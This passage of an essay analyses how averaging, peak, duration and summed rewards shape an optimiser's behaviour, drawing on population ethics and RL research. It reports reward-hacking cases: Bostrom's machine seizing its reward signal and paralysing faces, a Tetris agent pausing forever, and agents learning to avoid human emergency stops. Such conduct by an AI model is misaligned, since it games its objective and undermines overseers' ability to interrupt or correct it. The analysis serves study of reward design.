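Judged by the average, creating the person with the terrible life is the better choice. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion, meaning that adding people who suffer can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. This can happen even when the numbers of people added are closer. Adding just five people at 5 gives an average of 9.76, which is lower than the average after adding one person at −10.

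A total never leads to this conclusion, because every life above zero raises the total and every life below zero lowers it. Averaging over all lives, instead of over the people alive at each moment, doesn't avoid the conclusion, because the choice is about who will be created and nobody dies.

A smile can't score below zero, but an average reward can still favour adding a suffering being over adding happy ones. Suppose the 100 people each score 10, and the optimiser can add either one being that never smiles because it is always in pain, or 100 happy beings that each score 5. The average is 9.9 with the suffering being and 7.5 with the happy ones.

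Averaging gives even stranger results when everybody's life is bad. Suppose the only person in the world has a well-being of −10. The optimiser can lower this person's well-being to −11 and add nine people at −9. The average rises from −10 to −9.2, although the original person is worse off and all the new people would be better off not existing. The new people dilute the original person's misery just as additional tokens dilute the penalty on a wrong answer.

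### The case for averaging

Pressman (2015), in *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism*, notes that nearly all philosophers have come to reject the theory as absurd. He argues that it is still the right theory of population ethics, since every such theory seems to have unpalatable implications. Average utilitarianism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. In Huemer's example, the average falls from 100 in world A to 3 in world Z, so the theory ranks A higher. If the average covers all lives, Hurka's distinction answers the objection about killing people with good lives ahead of them.

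The economist John Harsanyi argued for averaging by considering someone who must choose between societies without knowing which member they will be. If they have an equal chance of being each member, their expected well-being is the society's average. They would therefore prefer a society with scores of 9 and 8, where they can expect 8.5, to one with scores of 9, 8 and 2, where they can expect 6.33.

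This argument doesn't support removing anyone. If the three people already exist and you could be any of them, removing the person at 2 means a one-in-three chance that you are the one who dies. If death counts as zero, your expected well-being falls from 6.33 to 5.67, the same figure as on the fixed roster.

The argument also doesn't settle how many people there should be, because it guarantees you a place in whichever society you choose. Suppose instead that you could be any of ten possible people, and those who never exist count as zero. The larger society then gives you an expected 1.9 and the smaller one 1.7, so you would choose the larger one, which has the higher total. A defender of averaging can reply that it makes no sense to imagine being someone who never exists. This is a serious reply, but it doesn't explain why we should choose who will exist from the point of view of someone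 who is certain to exist.

Averaging can even go against the interests of the only person a choice affects. Suppose one visitor is certain to be in the clinic's waiting room, and there is a 50% chance that nine others will come too. The robot has to choose a joke in advance. The first joke would make the visitor smile at 5 in either case. The second would make them smile at 6 if they are alone but only 2 if the room is full. The other nine would react in the same way to both jokes. The visitor's expected smile is 5 with the first joke and 4 with the second, so the first is better for them and no worse for anyone else. But their smile makes up the whole average when they are alone and only a tenth of it when the room is full. It contributes

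½ × 5 + ½ × (5 ÷ 10) = 2.75

to the expected average with the first joke, and

½ × 6 + ½ × (2 ÷ 10) = 3.1

with the second. A robot that maximises the expected average therefore tells the second joke.

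## Peak: rewarding only the most intense smile

In option D of the ten-hour example, one person smiles at 10 for half an hour and the other three never smile. If those three smiled at 9 all day, D's peak would still be 10. Once one person has reached 10, raising another from 2 to 9 or lowering them to 2 again doesn't change the peak. Removing people who smile faintly raises an average but not a peak, and helping them doesn't raise the peak either.

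In the resource model with 1,000 units and k = 1, the peak, like the average, is highest when one being gets everything. A peak favours this concentration whenever more resources make a smile broader, while a total favours it only in special cases, such as a utility monster whose smile broadens faster the more it receives.

If the scale stops at 10, the optimiser needs only 101 units to reach the top, and using the other 899 would not increase its reward. This is the best argument for giving a peak reward to a powerful system. But after someone has smiled at 10, every policy has the same score, so the reward would give the robot no reason to choose between telling more jokes, switching itself off and insulting everyone in the room. Its behaviour would depend on something else, such as habits left over from training.

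Uncertainty can make additional people valuable again, because each one is another chance of a higher peak. Suppose each person's best smile is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, independently of the others. The expected highest smile among n people is then 10n/(n + 1), which is 5 for one person, about 9.1 for ten and 9.9 for 99.

### Gambling after a good result

Let b be the highest reward so far and X the next reward, which is uncertain. The expected peak after receiving X is

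b + E[max(X − b, 0)],

where E stands for the expected value. Every outcome below b adds zero, so a mild disappointment and a disaster count the same. All that matters is how likely X is to beat b, and by how much.

*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) illustrates this with an agent that first receives a guaranteed reward of 6. It then chooses between a gamble that pays 12 or 0 and a safer option that pays 9 or 7, each with equal chances. If it gambles, its highest reward will be 12 or 6, so the expected maximum is 9. The safer option gives an expected maximum of 8. The expected sums are 12 for the gamble and 14 for the safer option, so an agent maximising the sum would choose the safer option instead.

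The gamble is attractive only because the agent already has the 6, which protects it from the 0. The choice changes with the best reward so far:

| Best reward so far | Expected maximum after the gamble | Expected maximum after the safer option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | **8** |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | **9** | 8 |
| 9 | **10.5** | 9 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 |

An agent that maximises a peak therefore has to remember its best reward so far. Two agents facing the same options should choose differently if one has already had a 6 and the other has had nothing. An agent that maximises a sum doesn't need this memory, because the gamble adds 6 on average and the safer option adds 8, whatever came before.

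Veviurko and colleagues let the policy depend on the best reward so far as well as on the current situation. An earlier method compared the 6 with the *expected* next reward. That gives the gamble a value of max(6, 6) = 6 and the safer option a value of max(6, 8) = 8, so the agent wrongly chooses the safer option. The shortcut works if the agent knows exactly what each action will bring. In that case, the agent also doesn't need to remember its best reward so far, because its best plan is to aim for the highest reward still available.

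### No reason to stay at the peak

Veviurko and colleagues wanted a simpler way to reward an agent for reaching a goal. When rewards are summed, small ones along the way can add up to more than the reward for finishing, as they did for the bicycle and the boat. If only the largest reward counts, the designer just has to give the goal the highest reward, because collecting smaller rewards repeatedly adds nothing.

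The researchers tested this in mazes where the agent steered a ball towards a goal. In one set of tests, rewards were larger nearer the goal and appeared in every cell, or only in every second, third or fourth cell. The maximum-reward versions of two standard learning methods worked at every spacing, but the ordinary versions tended to learn an inferior policy when the rewards were further apart. In another test, a robot arm had to push or slide a puck to a target. A maximum-reward method learned both tasks, while its ordinary counterpart learned neither. These tests favour maximum-reward methods because the researchers judged success by whether the agent reached the goal.

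They suggest that the agents did well partly because they had no incentive to linger at a small reward. After receiving a 6, an agent can't end up with a score below 6, so leaving is never worse than staying. (The paper's conclusion calls such agents "more prone" to getting stuck, but this looks like a slip, since it gives the same lack of incentive as the reason.)

Under a peak rule, a smile at 10 scores the same whether it lasts for a second or a century, so the rule by itself gives the machine no reason to freeze anyone's face. The permanent beaming smiles in Bostrom's example would score higher than brief ones only if the reward also counted each moment they lasted.

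A discount does give the agent a reason to hurry. The discounted maximum is

max(r₁, γr₂, γ²r₃, …).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an immediate smile of 6 scores higher than a smile of 10 five steps later, because 10 × 0.9⁵ is about 5.9. From that step on, even the broadest possible smile can't improve the score.

### The same rewards under different rules

Tang and colleagues kept the rewards fixed and changed only how the agent combined them. In one experiment, the agent crossed a three-by-four grid. Each step carried a small penalty, which varied across the grid, and reaching the opposite corner earned a positive reward. With a discounted maximum, the agent ignored the penalties and favoured a short path. With a minimum, it avoided risk, and with a mean, it maximised its reward per step.

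In another experiment, the agent had to land a simulated spacecraft on the Moon. The five rules produced different flights:

| Rule | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Smooth descent with little wasted fuel |
| Discounted maximum | Aggressive thrust and erratic flight, with a higher risk of a hard landing |
| Minimum | Cautious descent without sudden changes in thrust |
| Sum plus maximum | Similar to the sum, but slightly more aggressive |
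| Sum minus variance | Stays in the air until the mission ends |

The formula would lead us to expect the recklessness under the maximum. A crash brings a large negative reward, but this doesn't change the maximum if any earlier reward was higher.

Variance measures how much the rewards differ from their average. Subtracting it to discourage erratic flying also penalises a successful landing, which brings an unusually large reward. Suppose a flight earns 0 for nine steps and 100 for landing on the tenth. Ignoring the discount, its sum is 100 and its variance is 900, so it scores −800. A craft that hovers for all ten steps and earns nothing scores 0.

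Tang and colleagues based their descriptions on sample flights and on averages over four training runs, so the details may not apply to other landers. Even so, ignoring penalties did little harm in the grid, where they were small, but was dangerous for a lander that could crash.

### The best of k attempts

Developers of language models often let a model try a problem several times and keep its best answer. If a program can check the answers, developers can measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For answers with graded scores, the equivalent is max@k, the expected highest score among k attempts.

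If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

This measure favours a model that has some chance on every problem. Suppose one model solves each problem half the time, while another always solves half the problems and never the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass@8 of 99.6%, while the second stays at 50%.

Ordinary training rewards each attempt separately and can push a model towards the second pattern. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems. Its pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but its pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%, and its answers became less varied. They report that training directly on max@k raised that score by up to 3.7 percentage points over other methods. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026)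 describes the main aim of this kind of training as keeping a model's answers varied.

Researchers have found different effects of pass@k training on single attempts. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ordinary training on a set of puzzles. For a 7-billion-parameter model, pass@1 was 12.9% after ordinary training and 17.9% after pass@k training. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were about the same, at 45.2% and 44.5%. Pass@k training also kept the models' answers more varied. A further round of ordinary training after pass@k training raised the smaller model's pass@1 to 30.8%.

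Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on pass@8 for mathematics problems. Averaged over five runs, pass@8 rose by 1.65 percentage points, but pass@1 fell by 2.40, from 70.1% to 67.7%.

For any one problem, the two measures can't conflict, because raising p raises both. The conflict comes from training one model on many problems. Training on pass@k multiplies each problem's influence by

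k(1 − p)^(k − 1).

With k = 8, this weight is about 3.8 for a problem the model solves one time in ten, and 0.0000008 for one it solves nine times in ten. If learning to solve the hard problem makes the model worse at the easy one, training on pass@8 barely penalises the decline. In Barakat and colleagues' experiment, the changes that would most improve pass@8 increasingly worked against pass@1 as training went on.

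This may help reconcile their result with that of Chen and colleagues. The 7-billion-parameter model started with a pass@1 of 4.7% on the puzzles, so it had few easy problems to get worse at, while Barakat and colleagues' model already solved 70% of its problems.

A model can also make its attempts one after another and learn from the earlier ones. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it then needs a memory, much as Veviurko and colleagues' agents did. For example, a model might have two attempts and two methods, a safe one that scores ½ nine times in ten and otherwise 0, and a risky one that scores 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0. The best plan that ignores the first result is to use each method once, for an expected best score of 0.5875. The model can raise this to 0.6075 by starting with the safe method, then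 switching to the risky one if the first attempt scored ½ or repeating the safe one if it scored 0.

Poiani and colleagues show that the model needs to track only its current situation, its best score from earlier attempts and its running total in the present one. They also show that learning the best policy for K attempts takes about K times as much data as ordinary reinforcement learning. With many attempts, even a small chance of a large reward becomes valuable, so the model has to estimate that chance more precisely.

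Scoring by the best attempt makes sense here because somebody can throw the failures away. A programmer who tests eight answers and uses the one that passes loses little more than computing time on the other seven. The waiting-room robot can't throw away its failed jokes, because visitors have already heard them.

### Remembered ratings

People also give extra weight to peaks when they look back on an experience. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had volunteers hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, they held the other hand at 14 °C for 60 seconds, then for another 30 while the water warmed to 15 °C. For most of them, the warmer water was still painful but distinctly less so. A significant majority chose the longer trial when they had to repeat one.

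This fits the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last moment, and largely ignore how long it lasted. A simple score averages the two. Suppose the discomfort is a steady 8 for the first minute and then falls evenly to 5 during the extra half-minute. The peak-end score falls from 8 to (8 + 5) ÷ 2 = 6.5, although the volunteer has had 30 more seconds of pain.

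In 1996, Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman reported a similar pattern in hospital patients. They recorded pain in real time during 154 colonoscopies and 133 lithotripsies, which break up kidney stones with shock waves. Patients' later judgements of their total pain were strongly correlated with their peak pain and their pain in the last three minutes.

Researchers then tried to use this effect in a trial of 682 patients, reported in *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003). For a randomly chosen half, they extended the procedure by leaving the tip of the instrument in the rectum for a short time at the end. They hoped this milder ending would leave patients with a less painful memory and make them more likely to return for their next colonoscopy, which could find cancer early.

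A reward based on remembered ratings would encourage the same tactic without requiring such a reason. Suppose visitors rate the robot as they leave the clinic, and their ratings follow the simple peak-end rule. An hour of steady smiling at 6 gets a rating of 6, while an hour with one smile at 10, a final smile at 8 and 58 dull minutes gets a 9. The robot should therefore save a good joke for the end and can neglect most of the visit. If it has been annoying someone, it can improve its rating by extending the visit with a few slightly less annoying minutes. If it can choose when to ask for the rating, it should ask straight after a laugh.

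Remembered ratings may suit a film or a holiday, where people plausibly care about the shape of the experience and a good ending makes it better. That defence is harder to believe for the cold water, where the longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and then added more. Even if endings do matter, a rating that largely ignores duration gives the robot little incentive to improve the middle of a long visit.

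### The case for the highest achievements

Some philosophers have defended something close to a peak rule for human achievement. Friedrich Nietzsche wrote that humanity should work continually to produce great individuals. John Rawls treated this as an extreme form of perfectionism, the view that society should promote excellence in art, science and culture. Excellence is the only goal in the strict version of perfectionism and one of several in the moderate version.

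Parfit turned to perfectionism in 1986 to resist the Repugnant Conclusion. On the way from A to Z, the best things in life disappear one by one, starting with Mozart's music, until only muzak and potatoes are left. Parfit suggested that losing one of the best things in life could make a change bad overall, even if it greatly benefited the people affected. Ranking outcomes by their peak allows for this, because no amount of muzak raises the maximum, whereas in a total enough muzak always outweighs Mozart.

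Perfectionism is most persuasive about achievements that people can keep and share. Nobody has to listen to a composer's discarded drafts, and one proof of a theorem is enough for everyone who wants to use it. In both cases, as with a program that passes its tests, the best attempt provides most of the value and the failures do little harm.

Strict perfectionism has the same faults as any rule that counts only the maximum. It would justify any amount of misery for a slight improvement in the greatest symphony, and it gives the same score whether one person or a billion can hear the result. A moderate perfectionist can avoid both implications by also counting suffering and the number of people who enjoy the best things, but that requires a formula in which the peak is only one of several parts.

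The argument is much weaker for smiles, because one visitor's smile is not an achievement that later visitors can use.

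## Duration: rewarding a state that never ends

Under a duration rule, the waiting-room robot earns 1 for each minute that a visitor's smile stays above the threshold. A broader smile takes more effort to produce and earns nothing extra. Once the visitor is smiling, the robot stops earning only if the smile drops below the threshold, so it should try to keep things as they are.

In the resource model, where a smile of √x takes x units, a smile at the threshold of 0.5 takes 0.25 units. With 1,000 units and an upkeep of k = 1 for each being, a duration reward is highest with 800 beings smiling just above 0.5, while a total reward is highest with 500 smiling at 1. When upkeep is lower, the threshold keeps smiles from becoming fainter under a duration reward, because smiles below it earn nothing. At k = 0.01, a total reward is highest with 50,000 beings smiling at 0.1, and a duration reward with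 about 3,850 smiling just above 0.5.

The optimiser also gains by protecting a smile. If each minute carries a chance q that something ends the smile for good, the expected smiling time is 1/q minutes. Cutting q from 1% to 0.1% therefore raises that time from 100 minutes to 1,000. A new joke isn't worth even a tiny risk of annoying the visitor, because a broader smile would add nothing to the score.

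Bostrom's paralysed faces are close to ideal under this rule. In IEET's account of the example, the machine may decide that thinking up jokes is laborious and that paralysis is much more efficient. Paralysis also removes most of what could end a smile, such as boredom or bad news. But 1/q has no maximum, so the machine would still gain by using more resources to guard the frozen faces. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about a machine told to make a million paperclips, which keeps making more because it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded.

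### What a permanent smile is worth

If the reward at each step is the smile's intensity, holding intensity s for ever returns s ÷ (1 − γ), like any constant reward. A pure duration reward replaces s with 1 for any smile above the threshold. With intensity included, a permanent faint smile compares with a brief broad one as follows:

| Discount factor | 10 for one step, then nothing | 1 for ever | 10 for ever |
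|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

At γ = 0.9, a smile of 1 that lasts for ever is worth the same as a broad smile of 10 that lasts one step. At γ = 0.99, the lasting smile is worth ten times as much as the broad one, and it overtakes it after 11 steps.

An optimiser with a higher discount factor plans further ahead, so it also gains more by protecting a good state from change. If there is a 1% chance at each step of losing the smile for good, eliminating that risk raises the return by 9% at γ = 0.9, almost doubles it at γ = 0.99 and multiplies it by 11 at γ = 0.999.

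### Freezing too soon

An optimiser that plans less far ahead may freeze something worse than it could have had. Suppose the visitor is smiling at 5 and the robot can keep them there for ever. It could instead spend five steps preparing something better, during which the smile drops to 0, and then hold a smile of 8 for ever. At γ = 0.9, the two plans return

5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 and 0.9⁵ × 8 ÷ (1 − 0.9) ≈ 47.2.

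The robot therefore keeps the 5, although the other plan would give the visitor a broader smile at every moment after the fifth step. At γ = 0.99, keeping the 5 returns 500 and changing returns about 761, so the robot changes. The decision switches at a discount factor of about 0.91. At γ = 0.9, even a permanent 10 would not make up for seven steps of zero reward, because 10 × 0.9⁷ is about 4.8, which is less than 5.

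With a pure duration reward, the robot would not make the change at any discount factor. A smile of 5 and a smile of 8 score the same, so the robot has no reason to give up even one step above the threshold.

The same preference for early rewards affects agents whose runs end as soon as they succeed. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that, of two policies with the same chance of success, discounting can favour the one that succeeds earlier. Discounting can also favour a policy with a lower chance of success. At γ = 0.9, a 60% chance of success after two steps scores 0.6 × 0.9² ≈ 0.49, while an 80% chance after six steps scores 0.8 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.43. Setting γ = 1 removes this bias when every run must end, but it makes the sum infinite if a smile can last for ever.

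### The frozen peak

An optimiser has no reason to stay at 10 under a peak reward, or to go above the threshold under a duration reward. If the reward is intensity summed over time, the best outcome is the broadest possible smile, held for ever. The sum is no smaller if every moment is identical.

Yudkowsky describes a similar outcome in a passage that IEET quotes. He imagines an alien species that shares almost all human values but is much less prone to boredom. It might use most of its computing power to replay one perfect experience over and over, with trivial variations. Bostrom describes a machine that tries to maximise the discounted sum of its own future rewards, so it seizes control of the reward signal and holds it at the maximum.

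In his later book *Deep Utopia*, though, Bostrom urges readers not to reject permanent bliss by reflex, according to *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The review treats permanent bliss as the worst case in a world where people can do whatever they like, since anyone who finds nothing else to do can still live that way. Having that choice is easier to accept than a peak state held forever, which an optimiser would impose on everyone. The defence also depends on people feeling the bliss, but a machine rewarded for smiles would get its reward whether or not they felt it.

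### Agents that avoid the end, and agents that rush to it

In 2013, Tom Murphy published a program that learned to play Nintendo games. It used a recording of a person playing to identify which numbers in the console's memory tended to go up, then searched for button presses that raised them. In Tetris, it never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed.

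The program had no explicit reward for surviving, and Murphy suspected that it counted a paused game as modest progress because numbers such as the position in the music kept rising. Pausing could also help, as in Bubble Bobble, where the program paused for about a thousand frames when its options looked bad, then resumed when it found a sequence of moves that killed three monsters. In Tetris, waiting could not improve the position.

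*Gymnasium* (2024), a paper on a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, explains that researchers usually represent the end of a run as a state that the agent never leaves and where every reward is 0. An agent that expects positive rewards from continuing should therefore avoid the end, while one that expects only negative rewards should reach it as fast as it can. Adding the same constant to every reward before the end can switch the agent from one behaviour to the other.

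In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found both problems in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert. A second network, the discriminator, produces a number D between 0 and 1 that is higher when an action looks more like the expert's. Two common rewards, −log(1 − D) and log D, both increase with D, but the first is never negative and the second is never positive.

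Their example has two positions and a goal. The expert goes from the first position to the second and then to the goal. With the positive reward, a fully trained discriminator gives about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the second and almost nothing for going back. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns

0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77.

Going back once before finishing returns

0.3 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.3 + 0.99³ × 0.477 ≈ 1.06,

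because the agent collects the reward for the first move twice. The detour stops paying only if the discount factor is below about 0.73.

Kostrikov and colleagues also tried an untrained discriminator that gave 0.5 for everything, so the agent earned the same positive reward at each step whatever it did. They tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends if it falls. Because longer runs earned more reward, the agent learned to stay upright and reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations.

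The positive reward failed completely when a robot arm had to finish its task quickly, even with 600 demonstrations. The researchers then let the agent learn a reward for the state after the end, instead of assuming it was 0. If that reward is r at every step, reaching the end adds γr ÷ (1 − γ) to the return. The discriminator can then make the end attractive where the expert finishes quickly and unattractive where the expert keeps going. With this change, the arm learned the task.

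Later experiments showed the same pattern. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with positive rewards always ran until the time limit and failed to learn the task. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end a run. When failure could also end a run, negative rewards led to shorter runs but fewer successes than rewards that could be either positive or negative. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns that too large a penalty can make an agent take the shortest route to any ending.

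*HuMBLE* (2026) gives a humanoid robot a constant reward for each step to discourage it from ending its runs early. This makes sense for walking, where an early end usually means a fall. The same incentive would be dangerous in *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025), which trains a system to choose settings for patients' ventilators. The paper notes that giving an end-of-run reward at every step typically makes an agent prefer longer runs. Its reward for ventilator-free days avoids this by falling to zero as a run approaches its maximum length. The paper does not spread the reward for survival over the steps this way, because that reward does not shrink as the run gets longer.

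A reward can also favour doing nothing for ever. In *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024), an agent loses 1 each time it calls a simulator and nothing when it doesn't. It could get the best possible return, 0, by never calling the simulator and never finishing. The researchers therefore added a penalty that makes every unfinished run score just below the worst finished one. If the limit is 50 calls, the worst finished run scores −50 and any unfinished run scores −51.

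An ending can change what an agent learns even if it carries no penalty. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studied agents that a human expert can interrupt with an emergency stop. When each stop ended the run with a reward of zero, the agent lost all the rewards it would have collected later, so it learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate at the task collapsed. The remedy was to end the run but still credit the agent with the estimated value of continuing from that point, which *Gymnasium* calls truncation. A racing agent trained this way acts as if the race will continue after time runs out.

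A language model controls the length of its own run, because the run ends when the model produces an end token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes methods that limit this length with a penalty. One of them, LEASH, increases the penalty when answers exceed a target length and reduces it when they are shorter, so the designer doesn't have to guess a fixed penalty.

### From views to watch time

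YouTube adopted a duration measure to fix a problem with counting views. Its recommendations used to favour videos that attracted views, but a misleading thumbnail could attract views as well as a good video could. In 2012, YouTube announced that it would instead favour videos that increased the time people spent watching, both on the next video and on later ones. YouTube said it had already changed its suggested videos in March, and The Next Web (2012) reported in October that search results were changing too.

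YouTube later said that views immediately fell by 20% when it added watch time to its recommendations. It gave the example of a tennis fan who clicks on several videos of people talking about a Wimbledon match before finding footage of it. Counting views rewards every one of those clicks, while measuring watch time mostly rewards the footage.

Some creators responded by making shorter videos, hoping to raise the average share of each video that viewers watched. YouTube told them this would not help, because it was optimising for the duration of viewing sessions. Others made longer videos, which YouTube said could also backfire if viewers lost interest.

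In its 2012 announcement, YouTube took more watching as a sign that viewers were happier. This is reasonable if people stop watching when they stop enjoying themselves. But the later post acknowledged that "not all watchtime is equal", and its author admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore began to measure "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five in surveys, and trained a model to predict ratings for people who don't respond. This is still a duration rule, but with a four-star threshold, so a minute of a five-star video counts no more than a minute of a four-star one.

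A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to focus on satisfaction. In September 2026, the trade publication PPC Land reported on an interview in which Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said that no single metric is a good indicator of value. He gave the example of someone who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. He said the aim was long-term value to the user, with weights that vary between people and devices. PPC Land noted that the interviewer also worked for YouTube and that the company provided no supporting data, so outsiders can't tell how much watch time still matters.

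OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent as a measure of success. The company says it cares more about whether people have done what they came for, and that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Counting return visits doesn't reward dragging out a conversation, although it could reward splitting one task across two visits.

Some of the features that keep people watching have led to lawsuits. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies have appealed. In a second case, two teenagers blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive habits. Meta settled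 with both, and the companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people.

Autoplay and infinite scroll each remove a point at which someone would have to decide whether to continue. A duration reward would favour such features because they can lengthen a session without making anything in it more enjoyable. But a negligence verdict under appeal does not show that optimising for watch time caused the harm.

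### The oyster and the Drab Eternity

Philosophers have asked whether a very dull life could be better than an excellent one if it lasted long enough. In a 1927 book, J. M. E. McTaggart compared a human life full of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure with an "oyster-like" life that has hardly any consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. He argued that if each hour of the oyster-like life has some small positive value, a long enough oyster-like life is more valuable than the human one. He expected some moralists to find this repugnant, but he thought it was true.

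Roger Crisp turned the comparison into a choice by imagining that you are a soul waiting in heaven and an angel offers you the life of either the composer Joseph Haydn or an oyster. Haydn has a successful, cheerful and varied life and dies at 77. The oyster feels only a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath, but the angel can make its life as long as you like. Crisp used the example to challenge hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how well a life goes. The example also helps to explain why John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are of a higher kind that no amount of lower pleasure could match.

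Suppose Haydn's life is worth 10 a year and the oyster's is worth 0.01. Haydn's total over 77 years is 770, which the oyster's passes after 77,000 years. A duration rule favours the oyster after only 77 years, if its faint pleasure is above the threshold.

Discounting each year at γ = 0.99 makes an immortal oyster's life worth 1 and Haydn's about 539, but it does this by treating later years as less important. Haydn's last year counts for less than half as much as his first. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces this distortion, but if it is close enough to 1, the oyster's life is again worth more than Haydn's. At γ = 0.99999, the oyster's life is worth 1,000 and Haydn's about 770.

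Parfit gave a human version in 1986. He imagined choosing between another hundred years of extremely high quality, the Century of Ecstasy, and an endless life that would always be barely worth living, the Drab Eternity. Like the lives in Z, the second would offer only muzak and potatoes, but every day of it would have some value for him, so its total value would eventually exceed that of any finite life. Parfit still thought the Century of Ecstasy would be better for him.

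This is the Repugnant Conclusion with time in place of people. It avoids some of the original's complications because the same person lives either life, so we don't have to ask whether bringing someone into existence benefits them.

But rejecting the Drab Eternity is harder than it looks. Suppose someone with 100 years at a quality of 10 could double the length for a loss of 0.1 in quality. Most people would probably take 200 years at 9.9, and then 400 years at 9.8. After 99 such trades, the quality is 0.1 and the life lasts 100 × 2⁹⁹ years. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have both developed arguments of this kind. Anyone who prefers the Century of Ecstasy must either reject at least one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better. Parfit's perfectionist reply about losing the best things in life can be made here too, but each trade changes the quality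 so little that it is hard to say where the loss happens.

### When moments add up

In 1997, Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin set out conditions under which the value of an experience is the sum of the values of its moments. In ordinary language, they are:

1. Adding a neutral period, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, doesn't change the value of the whole.
2. Making a moment better never lowers the value of the whole.
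3. If an experience consists of two parts, replacing one of them with a better one raises the value of the whole.

They proved that these conditions hold exactly when we can rank experiences by

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is how good the experience feels at time t. The function v converts this into a value. It never falls as u rises, and it gives a neutral moment a value of 0.

The theorem also helps with smiling's lack of a natural unit. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin need only a ranking of moments to start with, because comparisons of duration then determine v. If one minute at 8 is as good as two minutes at 5, then v(8) is twice v(5).

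Applied to one person's smiles, a total meets all three conditions. So does duration, if v is 0 up to the threshold and 1 above it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a total to a duration. The other rules each break at least one condition:

- An average breaks the first, because an hour at 6 followed by a neutral hour averages 3.
- A count breaks the second, because filling the pause between two smiles with a third leaves one long smile.
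- A peak breaks the third, because raising the best moment of the morning from 6 to 8 changes nothing if the afternoon reaches 10.

The discounted return also breaks the first condition, because a neutral hour at the start delays everything after it. The peak-end rule breaks it too, because a neutral hour at the end changes the final moment.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin also require the score for each moment to reflect everything relevant about how it feels, including the effects of earlier moments. If the hundredth repetition of a joke is tedious, the score at that moment must reflect the tedium. Smile intensity doesn't meet this requirement, because a face paralysed in a smile keeps scoring 10 however the person feels. The theorem therefore can't justify adding up smiles unless they track experience much more closely than they do.

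The most common objection is that the order of events matters too. In 1991, the philosopher David Velleman compared two lives with equal sums of momentary well-being, one that starts badly and improves and one that starts well and declines. Most people think the first is better. A defender of adding can reply that hardship feels worse after good times and that the momentary scores already include this. Velleman's example of a marriage is harder to answer this way. In one life, ten unhappy years end in divorce and a happy second marriage follows, while in the other, the couple learn from the unhappy years and become happy together. Even if the two lives feel equally good at every moment, the second seems better because the bad years contributed to the good ones.

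If Velleman is right, the third condition fails for whole lives, because the value of one part depends on how it relates to the others. This doesn't refute Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin's theorem, which concerns how experiences feel and leaves open whether anything else makes a life go well. But Velleman's objection matters much more for a machine that controls people's entire lives than for a short medical procedure, where the main question is how much it hurts and adding up moments is hard to fault.

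Adding a bonus for improvement doesn't by itself meet that objection. Suppose the robot's score is total smiling over ten hours plus twice the difference between the last hour and the first. A steady smile of 8 scores 80. If the robot keeps the visitor from smiling for the first hour and then holds them at 8 for the other nine, the score is 72 + 16 = 88. The robot would spoil the first hour to get the bonus, although the visitor would learn nothing from that hour.

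## Repairs: fixed lists of people, diminishing returns and mixed formulas

When Hibbard withdrew his first proposal in 2012, he offered a new formula in its place. Leaving out its probabilities, it scores a possible future as

U = Σ f(u_d) ÷ |D₀|.

The system's designers compile D₀, a list of the humans in the system's environment when it starts, and |D₀| is the number of people on the list. The sum covers everyone on it. The term u_d is the rating, from 0 to 1, that person d would give this future, judged by the values d held at the start. The function f rises with the rating, but more and more slowly.

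The ratings come from a simulation. One system, which does not act in the world, learns a model of the environment and everyone in it. A second system then uses this model to predict possible futures, and lets each modelled person, as they were at the start, explore a future and rate it.

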